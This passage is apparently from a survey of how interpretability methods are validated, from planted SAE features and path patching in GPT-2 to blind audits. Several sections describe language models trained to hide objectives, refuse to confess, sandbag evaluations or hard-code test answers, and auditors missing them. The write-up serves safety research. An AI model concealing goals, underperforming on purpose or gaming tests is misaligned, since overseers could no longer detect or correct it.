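Korznikov and colleagues tested what trained SAEs recover by generating artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. Some features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to happen in real models. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active entries, which nobody would know for a real model.

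All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the planted features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common.

The feature frequencies explain much of this gap. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all the activity, so an SAE can rebuild most of the activations while missing nearly all the rare features. This would be a serious problem for anyone looking for a rare behaviour, such as deception, because the reconstruction score would hardly change if the SAE missed the feature for it.

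Frequency can't be the whole explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, the same three designs still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One design closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. With so many directions in 100 dimensions, very different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well.

TopK recovered 99.9% of the equally common features. It allows the same number of active entries for every input, which Korznikov and colleagues think leaves less room for wrong solutions. TopK also came closest to the true features on a separate artificial benchmark in which features tend to occur together. But on real activations from Gemma, partly random versions of TopK stayed competitive with the trained one, as with the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK had done so well on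 the artificial data because those data were simple.

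## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

A random network can reveal false discoveries, because training put nothing there to find. For the same reason, it can't reveal what a method misses. Experimenters can measure both errors if they plant the answers themselves, as Korznikov and colleagues did with their artificial features. Suppose they build 20 mechanisms into a network and an analyst reports 30, of which 12 are right:

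misses = 8 / 20 = 40%

false discoveries = 18 / 30 = 60%

An analyst can avoid all false discoveries by reporting nothing, or avoid all misses by reporting every component in the network.

### A fake signal in the LIGO data

LIGO's two American detectors look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space-time that Einstein's theory predicts. In 2010 nobody had detected one directly. LIGO and its European partner Virgo had agreed to let a few colleagues secretly add fake signals to the data. According to *LIGO Virgo firedrills*, three or four people chose a small number of signals, possibly none, and recorded their choice in an envelope. The detectors recorded anything added in certain data channels, which the analysts promised not to look at. If the envelope was empty, the scientists would submit their paper as it stood.

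On 16 September 2010, LIGO's scientists detected a strong signal that, unknown to them, had been planted as a test. It swept upwards in frequency, as physicists expect when two black holes or neutron stars spiral together. According to LIGO's account, hundreds of scientists looked for an instrumental cause and found none. They calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years, wrote a paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. They learned that the signal was fake on 14 March 2011, when they opened an envelope containing the answer.

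According to slides from LIGO (2017), the secrecy countered confirmation bias in both directions. Scientists hoping for a Nobel Prize had to remember that the signal might be fake, while those sure it was fake had to remember that the envelope might be empty. The exercise showed that the scientists could find a signal of this kind. It was a weaker test of whether they would announce a false discovery, since nobody had planted a convincing burst of noise.

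The planted answer also contained mistakes. The signal had looked like two black holes in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, but the details in the envelope were for a black hole and a neutron star somewhere else. Within hours the scientists traced the discrepancy to the software that created the fake signal. The software used an outdated model of the signal and had a sign error at one detector. Once the scientists allowed for these errors, their analysis gave the right values.

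### Neuroscience on a microchip

Engineers know exactly how a microprocessor works because people designed it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording used one to test standard methods of brain research. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers, and treated the start-up of three video games as its behaviour.

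"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip that ran three video games, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, but it would be a mistake to call them "Donkey Kong transistors", because transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need and another doesn't. A blind test wouldn't catch this mistake, because the effect of removing the transistors is real and would appear every time.

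Some transistors also switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording suspect that the transistors' activity differed between stages of the game. Another method estimated which parts of the chip influence each other by checking whether past activity in one part helps predict activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers, which hold small amounts of working data, affect a part called the accumulator. In one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in another it indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

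Jonas and Kording caution against generalising from chips to brains. They also think removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation instead of loading a whole game. So the choice of task is partly to blame.

### Networks with a built-in mechanism

Interpretability researchers can build networks whose workings they know. Tracr, a tool from 2023, translates a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. InterpBench, from 2024, is a collection of small, partly artificial transformers with specified circuits.

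Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used ten InterpBench networks to test whether faithfulness scores pick out the better of two circuits. They added four tasks with published circuits in ordinary trained models, including the "Mary" task. They compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger one can reproduce more behaviour just by including more of the network. They made the alternatives by replacing some parts of the known circuit with the same number from elsewhere in the network.

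To score a circuit, the software replaces the signals from the rest of the network. The replacements can be signals from another prompt, average signals or zeros. It then compares the answers' probabilities in the whole network, p, with those in the circuit, q:

score = −Σ p ln(p / q)

A perfect match scores 0 and anything else is negative. Geng and colleagues averaged the scores over 100 prompts. On 100 new prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the whole network (for one task, how often its answer was correct). The replacement signals always came from other prompts. They called a pair misranked when the circuit with the higher score did worse on the new prompts. The table shows how often pairs of altered circuits were misranked, and the median difference in percentage points between the two circuits in a misranked pair.

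| Replacement signals | Built-in mechanisms: misranked | Median loss | Ordinary models: misranked | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another prompt | 3% | 0.5 | 6% | 1.0 |
| Averages | 6% | 1.5 | 15% | 3.0 |
| Zeros | 33% | 13.7 | 32% | 14.1 |

The losses in the top row are mostly too small to matter, and some probably come from cases where two answers were nearly tied. Suppose the whole network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.55 and "Rome" 0.45. A circuit that gives "Paris" 0.95 has the right answer but scores −0.69, while one that gives it 0.48 has the wrong answer but scores −0.01, so it is debatable which circuit is worse.

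Close calls probably don't explain the largest failures. In one InterpBench network with zeros as replacements, altered circuits scored higher than the correct, built-in circuit in 72% of comparisons, even though those altered circuits agreed with the whole network 61 percentage points less often on average.

Geng and colleagues also tested circuits found by four automated methods. When they used signals from other prompts as replacements, the score misranked 13% to 24% of pairs on the ordinary models, depending on the method, and 2.5% to 16% on InterpBench. The average loss was below two points in every case, so a researcher who followed the score would often have chosen a slightly worse circuit but seldom a much worse one.

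The researchers attribute many of these errors to the replacement signals. A circuit's parts normally receive input from the rest of the network, and may behave differently when that input changes. To test this, the researchers took 100 misrankings that also appeared on the new prompts and restored some of the original signals. In 96 cases they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts, and in 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. This supports their explanation, but they allowed up to 50 attempts per case, and restored signals can supply information that the circuit would not compute itself. It would help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking.

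Published circuits are a poor substitute for circuits built into a network. The ten built-in circuits agreed with their networks on at least 97% of answers, while a published circuit for completing descriptions of Python functions agreed with its network on 34%. Several automated methods found circuits of the same size that did slightly better.

### Blind audits for hidden objectives

A large language model is too complex to build by hand, but experimenters can train one to have a hidden objective and ask other people to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the reward model, the program that rates a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

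Interpretability contributed to this success, but the result doesn't show how much. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs as one of several techniques in the audit. Another, which requires no access to activations, was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it might reveal things it had learned to hide in its own replies.

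Teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or scepticism about AI regulation. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They also trained every version not to confess, using one of two methods. The agent could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. They ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

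With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, which reached 52% to 58%, used a second language model to generate many varied prompts and did not look inside the network. Among models with the weaker training against confessing, the five tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40% to 47% on average if the model had learned from documents, and made almost no difference if it had learned from conversations. Among models with the stronger training, these five tools lowered success by three or four points.

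SAEs did help in some cases. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 runs using chat alone and eight times using an SAE, which showed active features about regulation and criticism of government. The agent succeeded 14 times with an activation describer and 15 times with each of two prompt-generating tools. In other cases the SAE provided a good clue that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests, and its SAE features included "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent asked the model general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

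One tool added a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations, which often caused the model to produce false confessions of misbehaviour. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22%. Unlike Blondlot's observers, who reported rays that were not there, the agent read its instrument correctly, but the instrument's output was false.

AuditBench measures misses well but hardly measures false discoveries, because every model has something to find and an agent with one correct guess and nine invented ones still counts as successful. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave investigators three harmless models and two that performed below their real ability on some tests. The investigators classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.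 With more methods available, they got two right, slightly below the 2.5 expected from coin tosses. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the team that made them was trying to cause mistakes. But if all five had been underperforming, the same tendency to flag models would have produced a high score.

### Finding a behaviour and explaining it

An auditor who correctly reports that a model is sceptical of AI regulation has identified its behaviour, but may not know which computations produce it. AuditBench gives full marks for this, which is appropriate for an audit, but those marks are little evidence that anyone has read the network correctly.

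*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an explanation. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small Google model to follow hidden rules, such as when to buy a car, each depending on one to four of ten listed attributes. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest had no training in explaining. A language model then saw ten decisions and the output of one tool, and wrote down its guess at the rule. A second language model used that guess to predict further decisions.

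When the copies explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool for examining their internals. When their explanations were untruthful, tools that measure how strongly each input affects the answer improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. There was no reliable benefit from SAEs, circuit tracing or the logit lens, which converts activations partway through a network into predicted words.

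Zhong and colleagues found that the more successful tools tended to track which attributes mattered to the decision, while the others mostly reflected which attributes appeared in the input, and with what values. For example, a feature labelled "engine power" may be active whenever a car's horsepower appears, even if the decision rule doesn't use horsepower. The label would be correct but would still mislead someone trying to explain the decision.

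Even in *Pando*, Zhong and colleagues know only which attributes affect each decision. They do not claim that the trained copies apply the rule in the form they wrote it. The mechanism is known only in networks such as those from Tracr and InterpBench, which are much simpler than the models people want to understand.

### Does planted behaviour resemble the real thing?

Critics of planted tests argue that a behaviour added by brief, specialised training leaves unusually obvious traces. If so, a tool that works on planted behaviour may fail on behaviour learned in ordinary training.

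*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, a Google model explaining some code wrote that the function randomNum would return numbers from 2 to 9 for the inputs 10 and 2, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the experimenters renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent found thousands of such behaviours and tested their causes by editing the prompts.

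Karvonen and colleagues then asked another language model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. SAEs, activation describers and natural language autoencoders had all helped in earlier audits, but here none of them made the predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted secret often stands out in the activations as something that appears nowhere in the prompt. In the randomNum example, the cause is already in the prompt. A tool's output may include both the names and the mistake without connecting them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link only 0.6% of the time. However, the predictor could not run its own experiments, and some of these effects may be unpredictable without one.

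How experimenters plant a behaviour also affects how easily it can be found. Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation describers identified the quirk 41% of the time on average in models trained directly, and 16% of the time in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. The figure was 11% when the researchers blended the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which is probably more realistic. Diluting the training data with unrelated text did not reliably make the quirks harder to find.

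Zhong and colleagues reply that failures on planted behaviour are still informative, because a tool that performs poorly in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely to work in a harder one. On this view, planted tests are more useful for identifying weak tools than for confirming that a tool is good.

That reply assumes that planting a behaviour makes it easier to read, which is not always true. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that training had made them worse at conversation and made their written reasoning easy to tell apart from the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained the same rules by a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most general ability, so some of its failures in *Pando* may have come from this damage.

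Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model with a planted behaviour still resembles the original in its knowledge, conversation, reasoning and activations. They then audited 163 models with planted medical biases. For a racial bias, auditors reading the activations learned more about the bias from models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). For a gender bias, they learned less from models that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). Making planted models more realistic therefore doesn't make them consistently easier or harder to read, and there is no simple way to convert a tool's score on planted behaviour into an estimate for behaviour that arose by itself.

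## Changing the network to test a reading of it

Wood exposed the N-ray error because he could interfere with the apparatus. Researchers can interfere with any part of a neural network as often as they like, then restore the network exactly.

If a researcher raises the activation of a feature labelled "Paris" far above its normal range and the model starts to write about France, the experiment shows that the feature can influence the output. It does not show that the feature normally does so, because ordinary text may never activate it that strongly. It also does not show that "Paris" is the right label, since a feature for French names might have had the same effect.

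### Tracing a circuit backwards through GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used interventions to find the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, and it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the logit for the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the other name, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 (e^3.56) for the correct name.

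The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences. This comparison ignores every other word the model could have chosen, so it slightly overstates how well the model does. GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task was 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching called path patching:

1. They ran the model on the original sentence and stored its activations.
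2. They ran it on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name is repeated there, so there is no single right answer.
3. They ran the original again but replaced one head's output with its value from the other version, and only where that output goes to the final scores without passing through another head.
4. They measured how far the logit difference fell.

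After trying every head, Wang and colleagues found three in layers 9 and 10 that caused large drops. These heads attend mostly to the right name and copy whatever name they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers.

They then asked what directs the name movers' attention, and patched each head's output only where it enters the name movers. Patching four heads in layers 7 and 8 had the largest effects. Without the usual signal from these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Tracing back another step, they found heads that detect when a name has appeared before. Together, the circuit's 26 heads find the repeated name, turn attention away from it and copy the remaining name. When Wang and colleagues replaced all the other heads' outputs with averages, the circuit still produced 87% of the logit difference.

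They also tested whether the heads that detect repetition pass on the repeated name itself or the position where it first appeared. They patched these heads with activations from sentences in which only the name or only the position had changed. Changing the position had at least 88% of the effect of disrupting the four later heads, while changing the name had less than 8%. This test gives much better evidence for a label than removing the heads would, because the two candidate labels predicted different results.

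Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict what would make the model fail. If GPT-2 avoids the repeated name, repeating both names should cause mistakes. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, so the result supports the general account better than it supports the role of any one head.

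### Heads that take over when others are missing

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The researchers identified eight of these backup heads. They suspect the backups arose from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

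Someone who had only tried removing the name movers would have concluded that they hardly matter. Path patching revealed them because it changed only their direct contribution to the final scores, so the backup heads received their usual input and had nothing to compensate for. When Wood removed the prism and the reported spectrum did not change, he could infer that the prism was not producing it. The same inference can fail in a network, because the output may be unchanged only because a backup has taken over.

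*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats backups as a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the same result. Suppose a network answers "yes" if either part A or part B is active, and both are. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one part at a time will conclude that both are irrelevant. But either part alone also reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so a researcher looking for a circuit could give it a perfect score for faithfulness even though it leaves out half of the mechanism.

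Removing parts in combination would solve this, but 26 heads have about 67 million possible combinations, so Wang and colleagues tried a sample. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike for random sets of heads and for whole groups such as the name movers. But when software chose heads one at a time to make the gap between the two as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, most of the original 3.56. The circuit therefore leaves out something the model can use, even though the circuit does well when no heads are removed.

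### A direction that works but is not normally used

Features usually lie along directions, so researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole head or layer. If a and b are the activations for two inputs and v is a direction of length 1, patching from a into b gives

patched = b + (v·a − v·b) v

This replaces the amount of v in b with the amount in a and leaves everything else unchanged. Software can search for the direction that most reliably changes the output in the intended way. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that the search can find a direction that produces the intended change even though the network does not normally use it.

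Two units are enough to see how. Unit 1 is 2 when the right answer is the first name in the sentence and −2 when it is the second name, but no later part of the network reads it. Unit 2 is always 0 on ordinary text, though later parts would respond if it changed. The network's preference for the first name over the second is

preference = r + 2 × (unit 2)

where r comes from elsewhere in the network, which does the real work. It is 3 when the first name is right and −3 when the second is.

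For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the activations are (2, 0) and the preference is 3, so the network answers "Mary". For "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the activations are (−2, 0) and the preference is −3, so it answers "Mary" again. Now patch from the "Mary and John" sentence into the "John and Mary" one, along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

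v·a − v·b = 1.41 − (−1.41) = 2.83

patched = (−2, 0) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 2)

preference = −3 + 2 × 2 = 1

The network now picks the first name, John, exactly as it should if the diagonal carried the order of the names. Other patches between the same two sentences do nothing:

| Patched | Activations afterwards | Preference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | −3 | Mary |
| Unit 1 | (2, 0) | −3 | Mary |
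| Unit 2 | (−2, 0) | −3 | Mary |
| Both units | (2, 0) | −3 | Mary |
| The diagonal | (0, 2) | 1 | John |

The diagonal combines unit 1, which differs between the sentences but has no effect, with unit 2, which has an effect but has the same value in both. Patching along the diagonal turns the difference in unit 1 into activity in unit 2 and creates the state (0, 2), which neither sentence produces.

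Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They searched a block of 3,072 neurons in layer 8, between the heads that direct attention and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this block in the task. The neurons' activity is reduced to 768 numbers before it reaches the rest of the network, so at least 2,304 dimensions of that activity have no effect on anything later. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues also searched the residual stream just after that layer, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output and from which the name movers take their input.

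| Patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Best direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its unused part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All 3,072 neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its unused part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of 100% means that the two names tie on average, and a negative fall means that the right name's lead over the other grew. In the residual stream, the "unused part" is the part that the name movers can't read. The direction found there passes every check, but the direction found in the neurons loses most of its effect when its unused part is removed. As a control, Makelov and colleagues also replaced the neurons' weights with random numbers. The search then found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect did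 not depend on anything that layer had learned.

They found similar directions for facts in a larger GPT-2, where a patch could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. These directions may explain why researchers can edit a fact by altering the weights of a layer that does not seem to store it.

### Illusion or geometry?

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They had helped develop the search method being criticized, but their main objection is easy to check.

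Makelov and colleagues used a three-unit network as an illustration. The network copies its input into units 1 and 3, leaves unit 2 at 0 and outputs 2 × (unit 2) + (unit 3), so unit 3 carries the signal to the output. If the input is 1 and we patch unit 3 from a run with input 5, the output rises from 1 to 5. But raising unit 3 by 2 while lowering unit 2 by 1 has no effect on the output, so part of unit 3's direction counts as unused. With that part removed, the patch raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full change. Unit 3's direction would therefore fail a test that requires the patch to keep its effect after the unused part is removed, even though Makelov and colleagues considered that direction correct.

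Wu and colleagues also objected to judging a patch by how much it reduces the logit difference. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name gets the rest, the logit difference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. They regard switching 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that circuits spread work over several parts, so removing half of the difference by patching one part is a large effect. Wu and colleagues also pointed out that in the experiments on facts, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may do little more than make the network give one particular answer.

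The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got similar numbers, switching 4% of answers through the neurons and 70% through the residual stream. They too concluded that the neurons carry hardly any information about the order of the names, and they accept that directions like the diagonal will be common.

Nobody disputes that such a direction can influence the output, but researchers still disagree about whether it normally does so as part of the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that the neurons might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and that patching might separate them. They think this unlikely, because almost every layer in a similar position would need such a pair. They also concede that in the three-unit network, a different choice of coordinates makes the "illusory" direction look like the real one. Their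 case depends on treating heads and layers as the natural parts of a network. That seems reasonable for GPT-2, and patching the whole block and randomising its weights are more convincing than the test Wu and colleagues criticised.

In the reply, Wu and colleagues also looked for the order of the names in the individual heads of layer 8. No single head was enough to switch any answers. The two most important heads together switched fewer than 20%, compared with about 48% for the layer's whole attention output. A label for one head in the original circuit may therefore describe a job that many heads share.

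### Formal tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. If a circuit does what the whole model does, each should outperform the other about half the time. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the model's performance without it should be unrelated to the intact model's performance. If the circuit contains nothing unnecessary, removing any of its connections should do more damage than removing a connection added at random.

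| Circuit | Matches the model | Nothing relevant left outside | Nothing unnecessary inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python descriptions | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The "Mary" circuit | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The built circuits passed every test, which suggests that the tests are fair. But the failures are less damaging than they look, because a circuit that is always slightly less confident than the model loses every comparison and so fails the matching test, however small the gap. A pass can also mislead, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the matching test, or the test for anything left outside the circuit, would miss a real fault.

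They also compared the circuits with random ones. The "Mary" circuit reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits that included 90% of the model's connections, so it is far from an arbitrary selection. But they could delete about 20% of its connections without making it less faithful to the model, and about half of those in the circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

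The damage from removing part of a network depends partly on what the researcher puts in its place, which should worry anyone who relies on removal. In one test, removing the "Mary" circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement signals came from altered sentences, but not when they were zeros.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. This approach, called causal abstraction, requires a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. For the "Mary" task, one variable might record which of the two names is repeated. The researcher changes that variable in the algorithm, uses the mapping to make the matching change in the network, and checks whether both give the same answer. The score is the share of cases in which they do.

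Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, some mapping gives a perfect score for any algorithm and any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer's activations preserve all the information in the input and that, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations produces it. A flexible enough mapping can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variable itself and write back activations that produce the required answer, so the network only has to store the input and deliver the output.

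A proof that such a mapping exists doesn't mean anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained mappings on Pythia models and got perfect scores on the "Mary" task for models with random weights. They also fitted the algorithm to trained models too small to do the task, though less accurately. The largest model they used starts to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a complex mapping scored almost perfectly at every step, including before training began.

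The score dropped sharply when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check, and so is testing on a network with random weights. Scores from linear mappings, which can only rotate the activations, followed the model's real ability much more closely. Sutter and colleagues lean towards trusting linear mappings for that reason, but say they cannot justify this formally. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model.

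According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although researchers had found one in small networks trained to repeat sequences. That was a practical reason to keep using linear mappings, but these can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes cases where a linear mapping combines unrelated features that together imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible mappings make this likelier. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding such an imitation doesn't prove the variable is absent, because it may exist elsewhere in the network in another form. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even when an algorithm and a network respond identically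 to every matching change, this doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

### Steering by features

Researchers also steer a model by strengthening or weakening a feature, then watch how the output changes. If strengthening a feature labelled "anger" makes the model write angrily, the result seems to support the label. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that any such conclusion rests on assumptions that researchers should state. For an SAE, the main assumption is that its dictionary matches the features the network uses. For patching, one is that the patch does not switch on a dormant pathway. The diagonal direction worked by switching one on.

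Korznikov and colleagues edited facts about as well with a partly random SAE as with a fully trained one, so successful steering there couldn't show that training had found the right features. A fairer test of a feature's label would compare steering with that feature to steering with other directions at the same strength, keep the feature within the range it reaches on ordinary text, and include a rival label that predicts a different result.

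Without such checks, researchers may keep a label because the model's behaviour changed in roughly the expected area, as it did when the "honesty" direction in AuditBench produced false confessions.

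## Whether two analysts would find the same circuit

A researcher looking for a circuit has to make many choices, such as what to replace the removed parts with. Another competent researcher might choose differently and find a different circuit. Brain-imaging researchers have measured how much such choices matter by giving the same data to many teams.

### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

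In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the functional MRI scans of 108 people who had made decisions involving possible gains and losses. All but one of the teams had published this kind of research before. The organisers asked them to analyse the data as they normally would and, within 100 days, to answer yes or no to each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions.

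For one hypothesis, 84.3% of the teams answered yes, and for three others only 5.7% did. The other five divided the teams more evenly, with 21.4% to 37.1% answering yes. At 37.1%, 26 teams said yes and 44 said no, so the chance that two teams picked at random would contradict each other was

2 × 26 × 44 / (70 × 69) ≈ 47%

For the three hypotheses that nearly everyone rejected, it was 11%.

No two teams analysed the data in the same way, which is less surprising than it sounds. If an analyst can choose between three software packages, four amounts of smoothing, two corrections for multiple comparisons, two ways of handling head movement and two outlines of the brain region, there are already 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 possible analyses, and an expert could defend any of them.

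Teams with smoother maps of brain activity were more likely to answer yes. The choice of software also seemed to matter, but a further check supported this only inconsistently. Some differences came from mistakes. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams produced maps showing the opposite pattern from most of the others, and four of those teams had failed to separate the brain's response to gains from its response to the task in general.

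The teams' maps agreed more than their yes-or-no answers did. Teams with very similar maps sometimes gave opposite answers. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined all the maps, they found significant agreement about which regions were active. So some of the disagreement came from how teams turned a map into a yes or no. But applying the same cut-off and region outlines to every map left about as much disagreement, so earlier choices must have mattered too.

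Researchers had expected more teams to answer yes. When they bet on the share for each hypothesis before the results came out, the average prediction was 60% among people from the teams and 69% among outsiders. The true share was 37% or less for eight of the nine hypotheses.

Some such studies find less disagreement. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes a similar test of fNIRS, which measures brain activity with near-infrared light. At least 80% of the 38 analysis teams agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about the participants as a group. The teams agreed less on hypotheses with weaker support from earlier research, perhaps because those effects are fainter or because the analysts had less idea what to expect.

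### 15,840 ways to look for one circuit

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend multiverse analysis, which means analysing complex data in many different ways and reporting all the results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applies this method to a circuit. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how their high-risk AI systems work, and Mahale argues that a circuit is of little use as documentation if a second analyst with the same model and software would have submitted an incompatible one.

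The test used GPT-2 small and the "Mary" task. The software divides the network into 32,491 edges, each of which carries the output of one component to another. It estimates how much each edge matters and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. An analyst has to choose how to score the edges, what signals to substitute for the removed ones, how to measure the circuit's success and how strict to be. Mahale took every option from published software, and fixed the plan and the criteria for success before running the main analysis. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left

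6 scoring methods × 22 kinds of substitute signal × 4 measures of success × 3 thresholds × 2 versions of the prompts × 5 samples of prompts = 15,840 analyses

In 8,279 of the 15,840 analyses, no circuit met the threshold. For the other 7,561, a fixed program described the circuit as small, medium or large and as lying mainly in the early, middle or late layers. The descriptions differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common, a large circuit in the early layers, made up 41.1% of the descriptions, and the next, a small circuit in the late layers, made up 28.5%.

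The edges differed even more. Mahale measured the overlap of two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. The median overlap was 4%. Agreeing on how to measure success would have helped most, but 59.4% of pairs would still have disagreed. Agreeing on any other single choice would have left more than 70% of pairs in disagreement.

But the headline figure exaggerates the problem, because the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, which is nearly a third of the network. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same statement, and the totals imply that it was "large, early layers". The "small, late layers" statements probably came mostly from circuits with 10 or 20 edges. Much of the contradiction between early and late is therefore between very large circuits and very small ones, and an analyst who keeps the ten strongest edges is hardly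 answering the same question as one who keeps 10,000.

Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size, and did the same with circuits made of randomly chosen edges.

| Edges in the circuit | Analyses | Discovered circuits: pairs that disagree | Random circuits: pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
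| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
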